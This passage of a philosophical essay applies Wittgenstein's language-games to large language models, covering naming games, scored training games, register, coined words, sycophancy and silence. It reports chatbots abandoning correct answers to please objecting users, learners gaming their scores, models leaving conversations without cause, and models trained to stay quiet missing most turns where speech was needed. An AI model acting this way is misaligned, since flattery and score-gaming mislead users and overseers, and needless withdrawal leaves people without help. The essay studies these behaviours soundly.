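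Steels's naming game explains how conventions can arise without anybody deciding on them, which is a kind of explanation Wittgenstein never offered. It was also simple enough for physicists to analyse in large populations, and Baronchelli, who did some of that work, later helped to run the game among language models. Steels kept objects that both players could see, but he left out what people do with a name once they have it. Wittgenstein says in remark 49 that naming something is not yet a move in a language-game, any more than putting a chess piece in its place on the board is a move in chess. The naming game therefore consists entirely of what Wittgenstein regarded as preparation for a language-game.

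*Communication, Vocalisation, and Language* (2026) has a similar omission. It retells the builders' language in terms of reinforcement learning. With a teacher and some reinforcement, the child learns to associate the sound "slab" with a "previously established" behaviour of carrying. But a child who already carries stones for people who are building something has most of the language-game before she hears the word.

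### Schaul's scored games

Tom Schaul of Google DeepMind treats a language-game as a way to train a machine. *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (Schaul, 2024) defines it as an interaction protocol, a set of rules that could be written as code, for one or more players who take in and produce language, plus a function that gives each player a numerical score at the end. Schaul asks how far an agent could improve inside a closed system, with no new information from the world. Such an agent needs varied experience, which it gets by playing, and reliable feedback, which it gets from the score.

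This definition leads Schaul to recommend training on a great many narrow games, because it is very hard to write one score that measures good use of language in general but much easier to write a reliable score for a narrow game. In support, he cites Wittgenstein's remark that there are countless kinds of sentence. His example is a hypothetical system that earns a point for each new proof that a proof checker accepts, adds useful intermediate results to its collection, and eventually proves the Riemann hypothesis.

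Schaul quotes the passage in which Wittgenstein counts actions as part of the language-game, but Schaul's players only exchange language, so an assistant in his version could answer "slab" and never bring one. Schaul's games must also end and have a score, and it is hard to say what the score would be for thanking someone or praying. In remark 83, Wittgenstein describes people in a field who start various ball games, leave many unfinished, throw the ball aimlessly in between, and sometimes make up the rules as they go along.

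The largest change is in the standard of correctness. In Schaul's system, the purposes that matter belong to an outside observer, and the score stands in for what that observer wants. He worries that a learner will find ways to raise its score that the observer would not approve of. Wittgenstein's builders don't have this problem, because A wants a slab and can see whether he has one. Schaul says it is almost a tautology that any interactive way of producing data with usable feedback is a language-game. Under his definition it is, and that definition is useful to engineers. But because the claim is nearly true by definition, we can't learn anything from it about greeting or joking that we didn't put into the score.

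### Vartziotis's fields

Vartziotis (2026), in *Language as Mathematical Structure*, sets Wittgenstein's language-games against a mathematical theory of meaning. He imagines a space whose dimensions stand for features of meaning. Each word has a position in it and is surrounded by a field, much as a planet is surrounded by its gravity. The strength of the field of a word *w* at a point *q* is

*L*<sub>w</sub>(*q*) = *S*<sub>w</sub> · *G*(‖*q* − *q*<sub>w</sub>‖; *σ*<sub>w</sub>)

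Here *q*<sub>w</sub> is the word's position, *S*<sub>w</sub> is its inherent strength, and *G* is a function that falls as the distance from the word grows, over a width *σ*<sub>w</sub>. The field of a two-word phrase is then

Φ(*q*) = *L*<sub>1</sub>(*q*) + *L*<sub>2</sub>(*q*) + *κ* · *L*<sub>1</sub>(*q*) · *L*<sub>2</sub>(*q*) · *K*(‖*q*<sub>1</sub> − *q*<sub>2</sub>‖)

where *κ* is a constant and *K* depends on how far apart the two words are. Longer phrases add a term for every pair of words and every group of three. Vartziotis thinks that language models do something similar when they adjust each token's vector in the light of the others, and he counts the sum with "king", "man", "woman" and "queen" as support.

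The theory is exact enough to check by hand, unlike most talk about language-games. Swapping the two words in the formula leaves every term the same, so "house boat" and "boat house" have the same field. Language models avoid this by using each token's position. The formula also gives "Five slabs" the same field as a report and as an order, because the formula includes only the words and not what people are doing with them.

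Vartziotis gives two accounts of how his theory relates to language-games. His table comparing the two approaches calls language-games "epiphenomenal", meaning a by-product with no effect of its own. In his conclusion, language-games set the boundary conditions for the fields, and the two approaches complement each other. The second account is more plausible, because something outside the equations has to determine a word's position and the strength of its field. Vartziotis concedes that he has not specified how social context determines them. He also leaves experiments for future work, including a test of his prediction that people process words faster together when their fields overlap.

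### The rival explanations

Possible causes of a chatbot's behaviour include its training text and the rewards it received in fine-tuning. Murray Shanahan set out a third, the role-play account, with Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds in *Role play with large language models* (2023). A network that has learned to continue all kinds of text has also learned to continue the lines of all kinds of characters. If the text begins by introducing a helpful assistant, the network continues as such an assistant would, and if the conversation starts to resemble a story about a machine that fears death, it may continue as that machine would.

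Shanahan and his co-authors use the game of twenty questions as an example. A person who says she has thought of an object has one in mind, and her answers depend on it. A model that says so may have no particular object in mind. Its answers are consistent with one another, but if the user regenerates the final answer, the model may name a different object that fits them equally well. Newer models that write notes to themselves before replying can settle on an object first. But the example still shows why one shouldn't explain a model's sentence by assuming it has the same cause it would have in a person. On their account, the model, unlike a human actor, has no separate self that is pretending to be the character.

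Wittgenstein includes "acting in a play" in his list of language-games, so the role-play account borrows a description from human practice. It counts as a rival here because it implies that changing the character should change the behaviour, even when the parameters stay the same.

### Changing register with the setting

People write differently to a bank than to a sister. Linguists call a variety of language that goes with a situation a *register*. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) adopts the linguists Biber and Conrad's account, in which register depends on the purpose, audience and circumstances of writing, and some features are frequent because the situation demands them. Recipes, for instance, are full of imperatives because the reader is going to follow the instructions. This account of register is very close to a description of a language-game.

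Models change register too, but how well depends on the test. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) found that ChatGPT varied its style between kinds of text only to a limited extent, and only when given careful and explicit instructions, whereas people vary theirs by default. Jones, Satran and Satyanarayan (2024), in *Toward Cultural Interpretability*, were more impressed by Sydney's conversation with Kevin Roose. Roose typed casually, mostly without capitals. Sydney kept to standard grammar but ended sentences with emojis in almost every turn, as people do in informal chats. When it refused to give its internal code name, it apologised and explained why it couldn't, which is how English speakers usually soften a refusal. Roose ignored several of its questions without apologising. Later each accused the other of bad manners, and both apologised.

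The training text explains much of this, since it contains letters to banks and chats between friends, with plenty of signs of which is which. Fine-tuning would explain why a chatbot's range is narrow if people reward the same even, helpful manner whatever the occasion. If so, a base model's variation in style should be closer to people's than that of its fine-tuned version. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) developed a way to test this in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*. They generated counterparts to the texts in a collection of contemporary British English, did the same for Czech, and examined 16 models, paying special attention to the difference between base and fine-tuned ones.

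The concept of a language-game yields no predictions about base models, but it does help with the human side of the conversation. Jones and colleagues can say that Roose was being impolite when he ignored Sydney's questions, or that he was following the conventions of a journalist's interview, in which only one side asks questions. Which of these he was doing depends on the game he was playing, and we could not determine that from either party's training.

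### Picking up a coined word

In the *Blue Book*, Wittgenstein imagines someone pointing to a pencil and saying "This is tove". The listener could take "tove" to mean pencil, round, wooden or hard. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) compares this kind of teaching with supervised learning, in which developers show a machine labelled objects. Like pointing, a label doesn't specify which feature of the object it refers to.

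Definitions make the task much easier. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners," the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, describes a prompt that gave the model one made-up word with a definition and a sample sentence, then defined doing a "farduddle" as jumping up and down really fast. GPT-3 wrote a sensible sentence about a little sister doing farduddles during a game of tag. The training text is enough to explain this, because it contained countless definitions followed by examples, and the definition connected the new word to words the model could already use.

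Beran gave a sample without a definition. The same explanation covers his result, since a model that has the dictionary senses of "melancholic" and "euphoria" and whatever people have written about Stereolab will combine them, which is how he describes ChatGPT's answers. If the explanation is right, a model that had also learned from the sound of the songs would make better suggestions. The Wittgensteinian description raises a difficulty that better data would not remove. As long as only Beran has applied the term, there is no difference between a song that fits and a song that seems to him to fit, so there is no correct answer yet for a model to give. His friends don't know the answer either, but they help create one by agreeing about particular songs.

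This does lead us to expect that more training should help a model with words that other people already use, while for a word that only its inventor uses, talking with the inventor should help more than any amount of text. Someone thinking only about training could come to expect the same, but would first have to distinguish missing information from a missing standard, a distinction that comes from the remarks on private language.

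### Giving way when a user objects

A chatbot will sometimes withdraw a correct answer because the user objects. The reward in fine-tuning is the obvious cause. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2023 that people, and the scoring models trained on people's judgements, sometimes rated a well-written reply that agreed with the user above a correct one. Training that rewards agreement will produce it, as OpenAI found with the ChatGPT update it withdrew in April 2025.

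The best evidence for this explanation is how quickly the behaviour can change. BullshitBench gives models prompts that make no sense and records whether they object. The nonsense comes in the first message rather than in a later objection, but the model still has to resist the user. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that before the third quarter of 2025, models from every developer accepted such prompts at least half the time. By the end of the year, first Claude Sonnet and then Claude Opus were pushing back more than 70% of the time. Like their predecessors, these models had no body or childhood. If lacking a form of life had caused the earlier models to accept nonsense, new training could not have changed their behaviour so much in a few months.

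The role-play account predicts that the same chatbot will hold out longer if its instructions introduce it as a strict examiner rather than an eager assistant. This prediction does not follow from calling the exchange a language-game.

A researcher who studies whether models give in too easily to users has to decide what to count. "You're right" is a concession when the user has just pointed out a mistake, but an attempt to calm him down when he has only repeated himself more loudly. Sydney's apologies to Roose were polite and conceded no facts. Recording how often a model changes its answer groups all of these together, and a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score. To measure the fault, the researcher has to pair good objections with bad ones and see whether the model responds differently. Wittgenstein's concepts help her design this experiment by showing that the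 same words can be different moves in a language-game, but they don't explain its results.

### Keeping silent

In his blog post *Wittgenstein says*, the linguist Michael Franke begins with the objective of pretraining, which is to make the next word as predictable as possible. If our ancestors had developed language with that goal, he argues, they would have said nothing, or repeated one word forever. People talk because they have other goals, such as sharing information, making promises and greeting one another, and the objective gives a model no reason to pursue these. Fine-tuning adds one of the many language-games in our form of life, being a helpful assistant.

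Franke needed a fair test of whether a model can take part in the other language-games. Asking ChatGPT to hand over five apples would be unfair, since it has no hands. But it can keep quiet, as people do in conversation, so he asked it to be silent. ChatGPT answered, and he concluded that it does not speak English because it "does not not speak".

His first step is about speakers who choose what to say, while a network in pretraining predicts what others have already said. Still, the step has some merit. *MAP's not dead yet* (2023) searched for the single most probable complete output of several models. For the basic LLaMA model, it was an empty text for 70.7% of prompts, because the probability of a good answer is divided among many possible replies. If a million replies each have about one chance in a million and the empty reply has one in a thousand, the empty reply is the most probable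 output, yet it will turn up only about once in a thousand attempts. A chatbot samples its reply token by token, so it rarely produces the empty one.

*The Silence of the LLaMbs* (2026), an engineer's blog post, in effect repeats Franke's test on two small Google models. It used 60 prompts, 20 of which were requests such as "Say nothing". For nine prompts in ten, the probability that the model would stop immediately was zero to one decimal place. The most effective ordinary prompt, "Your response should be empty", raised it to 0.58%. When told to stop, one model wrote that it had stopped responding, added a smiling face, and asked whether it could help with anything else.

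The engineer guessed that the models had never seen an empty reply in training, and tested this by training the smaller one on a few. After five examples, the probability that it would stop at once when asked for silence was 86%, and after ten it was over 99%. A version trained on nine examples fell silent on 38 of the 60 prompts and still answered all 20 ordinary questions. In remark 149, Wittgenstein says that explaining an ability by the state of some apparatus requires knowing how the apparatus is built, apart from what it does. The engineer gave a full explanation by reading the probability of stopping off the network, forming a hypothesis about its cause, and changing the behaviour by changing the cause. Nine examples could not have taught a model to obey "Say nothing" if it needed a form of life to do so.

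Newer models can produce nothing under some conditions. *Cross-Model Semantic Void Convergence Under Embodiment Prompting* reports that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly returned an empty reply when asked to embody concepts of nothingness, but replied normally to control prompts. The software around a model also affects whether it can stay silent. In an ordinary chat, the program runs the network after every message, so the network cannot skip one. In *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, Ensign, Fish and Sleight (2025) gave models a way to leave a conversation, and many used it, often when they would not have refused the request.

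Besides obeying an order to be quiet, people keep silent because someone else is being spoken to, because what they were asked to watch for hasn't happened, or out of tact. These are different moves, and a speaker could master one without the others. Xin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several of these moves in *Can Omni-modal LLMs Understand Spoken Intentions?*, using 1,000 short videos in which people talk near an assistant that can see and hear them. The model had to give one reply or mark that none was needed. About a ninth of the videos called for silence.

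Xin and colleagues built pairs of videos in which the same request comes up in two different situations. For example, a woman asks what to do with the clear middle of a table. In one video she is painting and needs room to work, and in the other visitors have come to see the finished pictures and she needs somewhere to display them. The five best models mostly fell silent when a user withdrew a request. But when the speaker turned from the assistant to another person, these models made the same decision for both videos in 71.1% of pairs. Models with fewer than ten billion parameters were silent in at most 22.1% of the videos that required silence.

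Training models to hold back can make them hold back too much. *When2Speak* (2026) trained four models to decide, at each turn of a group conversation, whether to join in. They wrongly interrupted less than 1% of the time but missed 74% to 79% of the turns when they should have spoken. Voice models that listen and talk at the same time can also miss reasons to speak. *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed* (2026) found that a question or a pause made two such models more likely to start talking, but a false statement did not. *Integrate the Reward, Don't Sample It* (2026) left a model in silence for 100 seconds after its first answer. The model started talking again nine times in a test conversation when trained with one reward method, but stayed quiet when trained in other ways. Another model, asked about fast food, went on to list popular types of music festival.

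The reward explains the differences between versions of one model very well. The Wittgensteinian description gave a reason to expect, before anyone ran the tests, that a model which had learned to obey "Say nothing" might still answer remarks meant for someone else. An explanation from training could also predict this, but only from a list of the kinds of silence the examples had covered, and to draw up that list one must already distinguish them by their place in what people are doing. The description can mislead by making a current limit sound permanent. Franke treated one failure to stay quiet as the limit of what a model could do, when it was the limit of what developers had trained it to do.

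### The practices behind the patterns

Training explains why a model reproduces a pattern in text, but not why the text had that pattern. A natural compromise is to say that human practices explain the latter. Durt, Froese and Fuchs take a similar view when they trace a model's fluency to patterns that experience has left in language. Jones and colleagues also support the compromise. They borrow the anthropologist Dell Hymes's term *communicative competence*, the ability to speak in a way that suits the culture and the occasion, and argue that models have a good deal of it because the writing they learned from is full of it. In their view, this can make a model an active partner in making meaning, even without any inner states.

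The compromise works well for register, since recipes have imperatives because people cook from them, and models write imperatives because recipes have them. It also accounts for silence, though less obviously. Keeping quiet is a large part of how people talk, but when someone stays silent there is usually nothing to write down, and the record shows only whoever spoke next. A corpus can therefore contain a great many remarks about silence but almost no instances of it. So human practice explains what models learned to say, and the way people record that practice helps explain why models had to learn from a few added examples when to say nothing.

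The two halves of the explanation are harder to separate when a model gives way to objections, because people's habits enter at more than one point. The text contains many polite apologies, the people who score the answers prefer to hear that they are right, and the company decides which scores to use partly according to what its customers like. Training is therefore something people do, with its own customs and standards, and can't simply be the mechanical half of the explanation. For a newly coined word, the half about human practice is missing, since there is no practice for the text to record.

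Practices can affect a model only through the text and the scores, so a sceptic can object that they add nothing once we know both. Two communities with entirely different lives would produce the same model if they produced the same corpus and scored it in the same way. The sceptic is right about causes, but nobody can read trillions of tokens, and someone who knows how English speakers refuse a request can make a good guess at how a model will do it without searching the corpus. The guess can be tested. A model trained mainly on the writing of people who refuse without apologising should apologise less, and if it apologised as often as Sydney, the practice would not be the explanation.

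Explaining a pattern this way is work that Wittgenstein, in remark 109, leaves to historians and linguists. "Language-game" then only identifies the practice we are talking about.

The compromise also applies only to what a model learned from people. The two agents in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* had no human text to learn from, and the paper holds that "task reward supplies this practice". The reward explains their signals, and the only human practice behind it is that of the experimenters who chose it. Chatbots are partly in the same position when a computer scores their programs and proofs, because the scoring can reward habits that no person had before. Schaul suggests that an agent could eventually write language-games for itself to play. To explain how such an agent used a word, we might have to find out which games it had played, and human games would be a poor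 guide.
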